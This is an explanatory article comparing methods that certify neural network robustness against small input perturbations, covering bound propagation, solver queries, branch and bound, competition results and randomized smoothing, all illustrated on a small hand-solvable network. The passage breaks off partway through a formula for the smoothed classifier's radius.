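# Comparing methods that certify the robustness of neural networks

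## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a specified set will make a neural network predict a different class for a given input. Most research on certificates concerns classifiers, which compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. For example, a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign might guarantee that the network still predicts "stop sign" as long as no pixel value changes by more than one per cent of its range.

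The demand for such guarantees comes from adversarial examples, inputs that differ very little from an ordinary input but that the network puts in another class. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, show a traffic-light image in which one changed pixel turns "green" into "red" for a state-of-the-art network, and a medical record in which two misspellings turn "positive" into "negative". By their definition, the network and a person agree on the original input, and the altered input lies within some small distance of it. The person would give the altered input the same label, but the network gives it a different one. Rain in front of a car's camera can have the same effect without anyone intending harm. An attacker can find adversarial examples easily, because the gradient methods used to train a network also show in which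 direction to change an input. Despite more than a decade of research on defences, robustness to small bounded perturbations is "largely unsolved to this day", according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*.

### The smallest margin over a set of inputs

A robustness proof must first specify the perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs that the guarantee covers. This set is usually a ball of radius ε around the original input, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. For an input with two coordinates, the three balls are a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively. For images, a common choice is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness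 steps. The ball only approximates the set of changes a person would ignore. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees doesn't change its meaning but usually takes it far outside the ball, so Rando and colleagues treat robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness.

The second ingredient is the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The prediction is right while the margin is positive. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem,

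smallest margin = min { margin(x) : x in the perturbation set },

and the network is robust at that input exactly when the result is positive. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of more than twenty certification approaches, write one such problem for each rival class and require all the minima to be positive, which comes to the same thing. The set holds infinitely many inputs, so trying them all is out of the question, and the margin of a typical network has too many bends for simple optimisation to find its lowest point reliably. Li and colleagues record that the exact problem is NP-complete; the known exact algorithms can need time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

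### A network small enough to solve by hand

A tiny network makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, each of which applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0): it passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by zero. The correct class has the constant score 2.5, and the other class has the sum of the two neurons as its score. The margin is therefore

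margin = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The original input, or centre, is (0,0), where both neurons output zero and the margin is 2.5. The perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which is the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε.

How low can the margin go on that square? The sum of the two neurons depends on which of them are active, meaning which have a positive input:

- with neither active, the sum is 0;
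- with only the first active, it is x1 + x2;
- with only the second active, it is x1 − x2;
- with both active, it is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1.

On the square, none of these expressions exceeds 2ε, so the margin never falls below 2.5 − 2ε. The margin equals this bound at the point (ε, 0), where both neurons output ε, so the bound is the true smallest margin. It is 0.5 at ε = 1, zero at ε = 1.25, where the two classes tie, and −0.5 at ε = 1.5. The true radius is therefore 1.25, and the network is robust for every ε below it.

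Nobody can do this by hand for a network with a hundred thousand neurons, and automated methods make different trade-offs. A method is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. On the small network, a sound method certifies no ε of 1.25 or more. A method is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, certifies every robust input and finds a counterexample for every non-robust one. A sound but incomplete method might certify only up to ε = 0.8. For ε = 1, it would return "not certified", and the user could not tell whether the network is fragile or the method's bound is loose. Li and colleagues also allow probabilistic soundness, in which the method rejects a non-robust input with a probability of, for example, at least 99.9 per cent.

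The certified radius is the largest ε for which a given method can give a certificate at an input. For a sound method, it is at most the true radius. It depends on the method as well as the network, so a better method can raise it without any change to the network. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated ε and norm. The figure is hard to interpret without both. In Li and colleagues' tally of peer-reviewed results up to August 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was 68.2 per cent at ε = 2/255 and 40.06 per cent at ε = 8/255, both in the ℓ∞ norm.

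That definition includes the words "classifies correctly", but a certificate alone does not show that a prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that the prediction at the centre may already be wrong. In their extreme example, a classifier ignores its input and always returns the same class with the same confidence, so it is useless even though every input can be certified. A milder case occurs in the small network at the input (2,0), where the margin is −1.5. The network predicts the other class there, and still does so under all ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.75. If an attacker had moved the input there from (0,0), the wrong prediction would have a valid certificate. The labels in a test set would reveal this error, but the inputs to a system in use are unlabelled.

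### Why surviving an attack is not a certificate

The older way of judging robustness is to attack the network by searching the perturbation set for an input with a negative margin. If the attack finds one, the network is not robust on that set, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the attack finds none, such an input may still exist.

When ε = 1.5, the true smallest margin of the small network is −0.5, and the network misclassifies the point (1.5, 0), which is in the set. An attack that changes only x2 misses this point, and the smallest margin it can find is 1.0, at (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). A gradient attack that starts at the centre also fails, because both neurons are exactly at the bend of the ReLU, where software by convention sets the slope to zero, so the attack never moves. In the minimisation problem, every point that an attack tries gives an upper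 bound on the smallest margin, while a sound verifier gives a lower bound. Li and colleagues describe the two as approaching the same value from opposite sides, and add that an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would itself be a complete verifier.

Real attacks test only some points of the perturbation set, and many defences that withstood the attacks of their day were later broken. An appendix to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three studies that broke such defences. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven only hid the gradients that attacks rely on, and got round all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they tried, which dated from 2018 to 2020. In each study, the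 attackers adapted their attack to the defence. A sound certificate holds even against better attacks of the same kind, because it covers every point of the perturbation set, including those that no existing attack would test, but it does not cover changes outside the set.

### The families of methods, and two kinds of query

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Linear relaxation is a more precise form of bound propagation that bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. Solver-based methods write the network and the property as constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Branch and bound starts with a bound that is quick to compute and, if that bound does not settle whether the property holds, splits the problem into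 cases, typically by whether a neuron is active or inactive. Semidefinite programming replaces the network's constraints with a convex problem over matrices, which gives tight bounds but is slow to solve. Lipschitz methods bound how fast the scores can change as the input moves and compare that rate with the margin at the centre. Randomized smoothing builds and certifies a new classifier, which returns the class that the original predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. Some statistical methods run the network on many random points of the perturbation set and bound the proportion of the set on which it fails. They do not give a certificate in the sense above unless they can show that this proportion is zero.

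Writers call some of these methods "query-based", a phrase with two unrelated meanings. In the verification literature, a query is a problem given to a solver. Huang and colleagues use the word this way when they describe solvers that answer a query with "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". By convention, one asks the solver for a violation of the property, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of checking that a toy network's output always exceeds 30. To do this, one asks for an input with an output of 30 or less. The solver returns "satisfiable" with the input (1,0), for which the output is 24, so the property is false. A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check by running the network once on the returned input. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such input, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production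 in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a full proof of it can take a great deal of memory even for small networks.

In work on attacks and black-box testing, a query is one run of the model. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) treats the classifier as an oracle that takes an input and returns a label. In the "query attacks" named in the title of *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), an attacker runs the model repeatedly and learns from its outputs.

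On the small network with ε = 1, a solver query checks whether any point of the square has a margin of zero or less, and the answer "unsatisfiable" certifies the whole square. A model query submits one point, perhaps (1, 0), and returns the predicted class or the scores, which leaves every other point unsettled. Ashtiani and colleagues observe more generally that one model query is enough to find out whether a labelled input is misclassified, but finding out whether it is vulnerable may take many more, and for some quite simple kinds of classifier no finite number is always enough. "Query-based certification" can therefore mean an exact proof from the weights or an inference from samples, and readers can tell which only from context. The terms "solver query" and "model query" avoid this ambiguity.

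### How surveys sort the methods

The published classifications also differ. Li and colleagues sort methods first by completeness, then by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic, and then by the kind of network they apply to, such as feed-forward ReLU networks, general networks or smoothed classifiers. They knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic. Huang and colleagues sort methods by the kind of guarantee, distinguishing exact answers, one-sided bounds, pairs of bounds that converge on the true value, and statistical statements that a property holds with some probability.

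Much of the overlap in terms causes no confusion. Li and colleagues call solver-based methods complete and deterministic, and Huang and colleagues call them exact. The terms are more confusing for interval bound propagation. Li and colleagues class it as deterministic because it involves no randomness. Huang and colleagues reserve "deterministic" for methods that can establish either that a network is robust or that it isn't, so they put interval analysis among the one-sided bounds. Cullen and colleagues divide methods into "exact" and "high-probability" and list interval bound propagation as exact, although its bounds are often the loosest of all. They use "exact" to mean free of sampling, whereas Huang and colleagues use it to mean that the answer is decisive.

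Methods that rest on Lipschitz constants are classified even less consistently. Li and colleagues put them all under incomplete, deterministic verification. Huang and colleagues place FastLip among the methods with one-sided bounds and DeepGO, which searches for the global optimum, among those with converging bounds. They put CLEVER under statistical guarantees because it estimates the constant from sampled gradients. They also report the objection that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not itself a guaranteed lower bound. If that is right, and the reasoning looks sound, CLEVER's output is not a certificate, although it appears in a survey chapter on verification.

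### The yearly competition

Much of the current evidence on verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit; a typical one pairs a classifier of handwritten digits with one image and one value of ε. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours. A tool can answer that the property holds or that it is violated, or it can end without a verdict because of a timeout, an error or an "unknown" result. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no verdict scores zero, so a guess gains points on average only if the tool is right more than about 94 per cent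 of the time. Speed earns no bonus. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, however many instances the benchmark contains. They generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it, which the organisers run through a fixed reference program. In 2026 that input had to meet the original specification with no numerical tolerance before it could count against a tool that had declared the property proven.

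## Bound propagation and solver queries

Methods that read a network's weights either propagate bounds through its layers or put the problem to a solver. The small network is a good test of both, because its true radius is 1.25 and any smaller answer is a loss due to the method. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the values that enter neurons 1 and 2. Then

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

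### Intervals

Interval bound propagation applies the network's arithmetic to the endpoints of each range. On the square of radius ε, x1 and x2 both lie between −ε and ε, so their sum and difference both lie between −2ε and 2ε. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2ε. Subtracting two such outputs from 2.5 gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 4ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.625, which is half the true radius.

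The missing half comes from a combination of outputs that no input can produce. Neuron 1 outputs 2ε only when x2 = ε, and neuron 2 only when x2 = −ε. Reducing each neuron to a range discards the fact that both values depend on the same x2. In a deep network, this loss recurs at every layer. But the method needs very little computation. Li and colleagues put it at the order of l·w² for l layers of w neurons, the same order as one ordinary run of the network.

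### A line above and a line below

Linear bounds keep part of the lost dependence. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this kind. DeepPoly is a close relative. Both start with a range from l to u for the value z that enters each neuron. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active on the whole perturbation set and its output is z. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose range includes both negative and positive values, needs an approximation. Its upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, u(z − l)/(u − l). Its lower bound is a line αz through the origin, with any slope α between 0 and 1.

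On the small network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both outputs enter the margin with a minus sign, and a lower bound on the margin therefore needs only the upper lines:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε) = 2.5 − 2ε − x1 ≥ 2.5 − 3ε.

The variable x2 has cancelled, which did not happen with intervals, and the certified radius rises to 0.833. The remaining error comes from the lines. At the worst point, (ε, 0), each neuron outputs ε, but the upper line allows 1.5ε.

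In a deeper network, the same substitution runs backwards, layer by layer. The method starts with the margin as a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer. It replaces each output with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats until only the inputs are left. The last step is to minimise this linear expression over the input ball, which needs no solver because the minimum has a closed formula. For the ℓ∞ ball, it is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

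CROWN computes the ranges l and u for the hidden neurons with the same backward procedure, one layer at a time, so its running time is on the order of m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Since these ranges depend on ε, the certified radius has no simple formula in general, and Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, rerunning the whole procedure for each ε they try. In 2018 they could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, where tangents and chords replace the ReLU's two lines. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended it to convolutions, pooling and residual connections, and ran up to 17 times faster than earlier linear methods by using the structure of the convolution directly.

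### Tuned slopes and zonotopes

The free slope α of the lower line matters more than one might expect. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network's true output range is −33 to 18.89, while intervals give −56 to 32 and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3.

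The lower bound in that example has only one free slope, which Marzari and colleagues set to 0 for simplicity. Zhang and colleagues had proposed choosing 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. The neuron's range runs from −10 to 18, so that rule gives a slope of 1 and a lower bound of −66, which is worse than the bound from plain intervals. The best slope for these ranges, about 0.08, gives −40.7. A reasonable local rule can therefore give a very poor slope, because the right choice depends on what the later layers do with the neuron's output.

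α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound holds whenever the procedure stops. On the small network, the lower lines affect only the upper bound on the margin, so tuning the slopes does not improve the certificate. At ε = 1, that upper bound is 4.5 with slopes of 1 and 2.5, the true maximum, with slopes of 0. In a deeper network, errors in both the upper and lower bounds matter, because the bounds on one layer become the ranges for the next.

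Zonotope methods do something similar but move forwards through the network. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. The square becomes x1 = ε·e1 and x2 = ε·e2. The linear part of the first layer then gives z1 = ε·e1 + ε·e2 and z2 = ε·e1 − ε·e2 with no loss, since both expressions still contain the same e2. At an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the function in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position inside the band. Neuron 1 becomes z1/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)·e3, and neuron 2 has the same form with e4. The two outputs add up to ε + ε·e1 + (ε/2)(e3 + e4), which is at most 3ε, so the margin is again at least 2.5 − 3ε. In deeper networks, requiring the lines to be parallel can reduce precision somewhat. CORA and PyRAT, two verifiers in the 2026 competition, are based on zonotopes.

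### The Lipschitz route

A Lipschitz method limits how fast the margin can change by using the norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. A ReLU never stretches a change, so the product of the layer norms limits the whole network. For ℓ∞ changes, the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The first layer of the small network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the last layer has the single row (−1, −1), so both norms are 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5 and can fall by at most 2 × 2 × ε = 4ε, so the radius is again 2.5/4 = 0.625.

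The Lipschitz bound agrees with interval propagation at this centre only by coincidence. The product of norms is the same at every centre, whereas intervals depend on the actual ranges around each one. At the centre (−2, 0) with ε = 1, neither neuron can have a positive input, so intervals give the exact margin of 2.5, but the Lipschitz bound still subtracts 4 and gives −1.5. In ordinary networks with many layers, the product grows quickly because it covers the case where every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. Boopathy and colleagues list the global Lipschitz constant as scalable but too loose to give a useful bound.

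The Lipschitz product can also give a tighter bound than linear bounds do. In the ℓ2 norm, each of the two layers stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most √2, so the product is 2 and the bound is 2.5 − 2ε. That certifies a radius of 1.25, which is the true ℓ2 radius of the small network. With linear bounds, each neuron's input ranges from −√2·ε to √2·ε, and the same derivation as before gives 2.5 − (1 + √2)ε, which certifies a radius of only 1.036. The Lipschitz product is exact here because both layers can stretch the same change by their full norm, a situation that designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks try to produce.

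### Writing the network for a solver

All of the bounds so far come from a fixed amount of arithmetic, and when the result is negative there is nothing more to learn from it. A solver query keeps the exact ReLU. Mixed-integer programming does this with one extra variable a per unstable neuron, which may only be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, the output y of the neuron has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

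With a = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. The rest of the network is already linear, so a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can minimise the margin over all inputs and all settings of the binary variables. The small network has two binary variables, which gives four settings.

Before the solver fixes a for any neuron, it lets a take fractional values, which turns the task into a linear program that it can solve quickly. At ε = 1 the last two constraints are y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 2 − 2a, and the loosest choice of a allows y to reach z/2 + 1, which is CROWN's upper line. The linear program therefore gives the same −0.5 as the linear bound. It reaches this value at the point (1, 0) with a = 0.75 for both neurons, where it assigns each neuron an output of 1.5. In the real network, each neuron outputs 1 there. The solver has to branch on a to rule out this fractional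 solution, which no run of the network matches.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) approach the same question by searching for a contradiction. The logical part of such a solver chooses cases, and the arithmetic part checks whether the linear constraints of each case have a solution. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, and its successor Marabou extend the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. They first relax the requirement that y equal ReLU(z) and find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. They then try to repair, one by one, the values that violate y = ReLU(z). They split a neuron into an active and an inactive case only if it keeps failing.

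On the small network with ε = 1, the query is whether some input makes the two outputs add up to at least 2.5. The solver might first try x = (0, 0) with outputs 2 and 0.5, which satisfies the loose constraints but not the ReLUs. If repairs fail, the solver can split neuron 1.

- If neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 2 alone must reach 2.5, and it cannot exceed 2.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, x1 + x2 must reach 2.5, and it cannot exceed 2.
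- If both are active, 2·x1 must reach 2.5, and it cannot exceed 2.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the square is certified. The case where neuron 1 is inactive was ruled out without fixing the state of neuron 2. Modern solvers also learn from contradictions. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the main track of the 2026 competition, borrows this technique from SAT solvers. It records which combination of neuron states caused a contradiction and never explores that combination again. In the small network, it could record after the first case that any violation must have neuron 1 active.

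Early exact tools were slow. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex could take several hours to find the exact radius for a single input to a network with 5 input nodes, 5 output nodes and 300 neurons.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two approaches by splitting the problem into cases, as a solver does, and bounding each case by propagation. A case is verified once its lower bound is positive. An attack usually runs alongside, since one real counterexample ends the whole search.

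At ε = 1 the linear bound on the unsplit small network is −0.5, which settles nothing. Splitting neuron 1 produces two cases. When neuron 1 is inactive, only neuron 2 needs its upper line, and

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 ≥ 0.5.

This case needs no further splitting. When neuron 1 is active, its output is exactly x1 + x2, and the bound is 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which falls to −0.5 at the corner (1, 1). So neuron 2 must be split as well. If neuron 2 is inactive, the margin is 2.5 − (x1 + x2), which is at least 0.5. If it is active, the margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, also at least 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 in all three cases, which certifies the input. For a general radius ε, the same cases give a margin of at least 2.5 − 2ε, so they certify every radius below 1.25.

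The quality of the bound inside each case affects whether the input can be certified, as well as how fast. With interval bounds, the case with both neurons active would still give 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, even though no ReLU is left to approximate, so splitting neurons would never certify the input.

A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the square into four quarters and applying linear bounds to each raises the worst bound from −0.5 to 0. This is still not enough for a certificate, so the two quarters on the right need another cut. In this example, splitting the input into four pieces is less effective than splitting on the neurons to get three cases. Which method works better depends on the network. An input with five numbers has few directions to cut, however many neurons the network has, while a photograph has thousands. PyRAT follows this pattern, splitting on the inputs for smaller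 problems and on the neurons for larger ReLU networks.

In the worst case, n unstable neurons produce 2^n cases. Good ranges reduce n before any splitting starts. At the input (2, 0), where the network predicts the other class, both neurons stay active for every ε below 1. The network is then linear on the whole square, and one pass of linear bounds finds the exact radius of 0.75 without splitting. These tools therefore use propagation to decide both which neurons need splitting and when a case is finished.

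### Many cases at once on a GPU

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers called a linear-programming solver for each case. These solvers handle the split constraints correctly but run poorly on a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast only when it does the same arithmetic on many items at once. CROWN consists of matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU well. *Fast and Complete* took advantage of this and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of 2020. However, its plain linear bounds ignore the conditions that define a case. For example, in the case where neuron 1 is active, CROWN replaces the ReLU by z1 but still minimises over the whole square, including points where z1 is negative.

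Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a multiplier β for each split. A small calculation shows the idea. Suppose both neurons of the small network are inactive, ε = 1, and one needs the largest possible x1. The square alone gives 1. But inactivity means that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at most zero, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only raise the expression:

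x1 ≤ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

Setting β1 = β2 = 1/2 makes the right-hand side 0, so the bound drops from 1 to the exact value, 0. Setting both to 0 gives the old bound. Any non-negative values give a valid bound, so β-CROWN can tune them by gradient steps together with the slopes α and stop after any step.

The multipliers also make it possible to detect empty cases. If the square lay further to the right, with x1 never below 0.25, no input could leave both neurons inactive. Raising both multipliers would then push the upper bound on x1 down without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so combining it with branch and bound does not give a complete method. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete. They also show that, for fixed ranges in the hidden layers, the best α and β give exactly the linear-programming solver's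 value. Since β-CROWN can also tune those ranges, its bound can be tighter than the solver's.

The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on these parts. In each round it takes a batch of open cases from a list and picks a neuron to split in each. It then computes the bounds for all the new cases together, with a few gradient steps on α and β. It removes the cases whose bound is positive and returns the others to the list. If time runs out, the lowest bound among all the cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

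Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network with 100 properties and a one-hour limit per property. The figures for the rival methods come from those methods' publications, so hardware may explain part of the difference.

| Verifier | How it bounds a case | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | mixed-integer solver | 2,850 s | not reported | 68% |
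| BaBSR | linear-programming solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | linear bounds without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | linear bounds with split constraints | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases as BaBSR but finished in a twentieth of the time, because it took well under a millisecond per case on average, while BaBSR took more than two seconds. The running time also depends on how the verifier chooses which neuron to split. The β-CROWN row reports results for a strategy that tries a few promising splits with quick bounds and keeps the best. With BaBSR's simpler estimate, the same verifier needed 509,609 cases and 226 seconds.

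### One fast answer or an exact one at an unknown price

The average of 118 seconds is a misleading forecast for a single property, because β-CROWN solved over 90 per cent of the 100 properties within 10 seconds and 3 reached the time limit. If those three count as an hour each, they contribute 108 of the 118 seconds. A single pass of bound propagation, by contrast, takes about the same time for every input to a given network, because the amount of arithmetic hardly depends on the outcome.

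Better tools have moved this boundary but not removed it. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of them timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time in total. Network size does not reliably predict how often timeouts occur. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the timeout rate was 6.58 per cent for one network and 14.33 per cent for a wider version of the same architecture. At ε = 8/255, the two versions had nearly the same rate, 1.34 and 1.32 per cent.

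The leading tools of 2026 work in stages. α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks, combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound, and adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. On smaller networks it uses a mixed-integer solver, with ranges from α-CROWN to limit the number of binary variables. Vibecheck came second with a similar mixture of linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits a case, finished ninth of thirteen in the main track. Working in stages also makes sense for users, because a fast first pass settles the easy inputs and leaves only the rest for the slower search.

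A time limit then affects the result, because inputs that time out may or may not be robust. In Kaulen's tests at ε = 2/255, the ordinary network had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent and the wider one 60.28 per cent. Counting all the timed-out inputs as robust would raise these figures to 72.62 per cent for the ordinary network and 74.61 per cent for the wider one. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear from these figures which network is robust on more inputs.

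## Randomized smoothing and the classifier it certifies

A verifier that follows a network's arithmetic becomes slow or loose as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids the arithmetic by certifying the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote of the original or "base" classifier over noisy copies of the input. With Gaussian noise, which shifts every coordinate by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the exact definition is

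smoothed(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(base(x + noise) = c).

A tiny change to the input can flip the base classifier's prediction, but it can't change these probabilities much, because the noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs cover almost the same region. Lecuyer and colleagues used tools from differential privacy to derive an early guarantee from this. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

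### The radius and why it holds

Let p be the probability of the top class at an input x, and suppose it is above one half. The theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter is that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every input within ℓ2 distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of its values lie. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.841 and 2 for p = 0.977. To give a sense of scale, a radius of 1.0 on images lets an attacker change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each.

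The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ, and the top class loses probability if the base classifier predicts another class in the places that have become more likely. The worst classifier has to keep the top class at probability p around x, so it can assign only a share 1 − p of the original noise to other classes. It does the most damage by choosing the points y where the shifted noise is densest relative to the original noise. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of densities is

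exp( δ·(y − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which grows only in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must lie at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, since the original noise stays on the near side of it with probability p. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), and this is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

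The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so the theorem holds for networks of any size and architecture. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the same step as a search for the least robust classifier with a given p. The formula is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its prediction just beyond R. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and R is its true radius for every σ. If the boundary is curved, the smoothed classifier's true radius is usually larger than R.

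### The small network under noise

At the centre (0,0), the small network has a true ℓ2 radius of 1.25. The nearest part of the decision boundary is the vertical segment x1 = 1.25, where x2 runs from −1.25 to 1.25. Beyond either end of this segment, the boundary slants to the left, so the correct class's region extends less far to the right.

For this network, p can be computed exactly because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are independent under Gaussian noise. With σ = 1, the prediction is right in three cases: both neurons are inactive (probability 0.250), exactly one is active and its output stays below 2.5 (0.461), or both are active and their sum stays below 2.5 (0.156). These probabilities add up to p = 0.867, which gives a radius of 1.11. If the boundary were straight everywhere, p would be Φ(1.25) = 0.894 and the radius would be 1.25, so the slanted parts account for the whole reduction in the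 radius. With σ = 0.5, the noise rarely reaches the slanted parts, so p is 0.994 and the radius is 1.245.

For a fixed p, the formula gives a larger radius for a larger σ, but p falls as σ grows. With σ = 2, the radius at the centre is only 0.59. With σ = 3, p is 0.498 there, so the smoothed classifier predicts the other class at the point where the original network's margin is highest. This happens because the correct class occupies only a quarter of the plane far from the centre, and most samples with strong noise land in the rest. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that for cone-shaped decision regions, the certified radius first grows with σ and then drops to zero, at a smaller σ for narrower cones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent with σ = 0.25 and 44 per cent with σ = 1.

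### From noisy copies to a certificate

For a real network p has no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with model queries:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on N fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the number k on which it predicts that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from k and N.
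4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the chosen class may have led in the first batch partly by chance. The bound in step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the smallest p for which a count of k or more has a probability above α. Researchers usually set α to 0.001. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the fingerprints used for matching images, gives an equivalent formula for the bound, the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1.

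For the small network with σ = 1, a typical count is 86,700 out of 100,000. The lower bound is then about 0.8636 and the certified radius about 1.10, so sampling reduces the radius by only about 0.01. On any one run, the procedure returns a false radius with probability at most α. This error comes from the random noise draws and does not mean that 0.1 per cent of the ball is unprotected.

Abstention does not show that the input is fragile. Step 4 treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability 1 − p, which is simple but can waste information. The full theorem has the radius

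R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),
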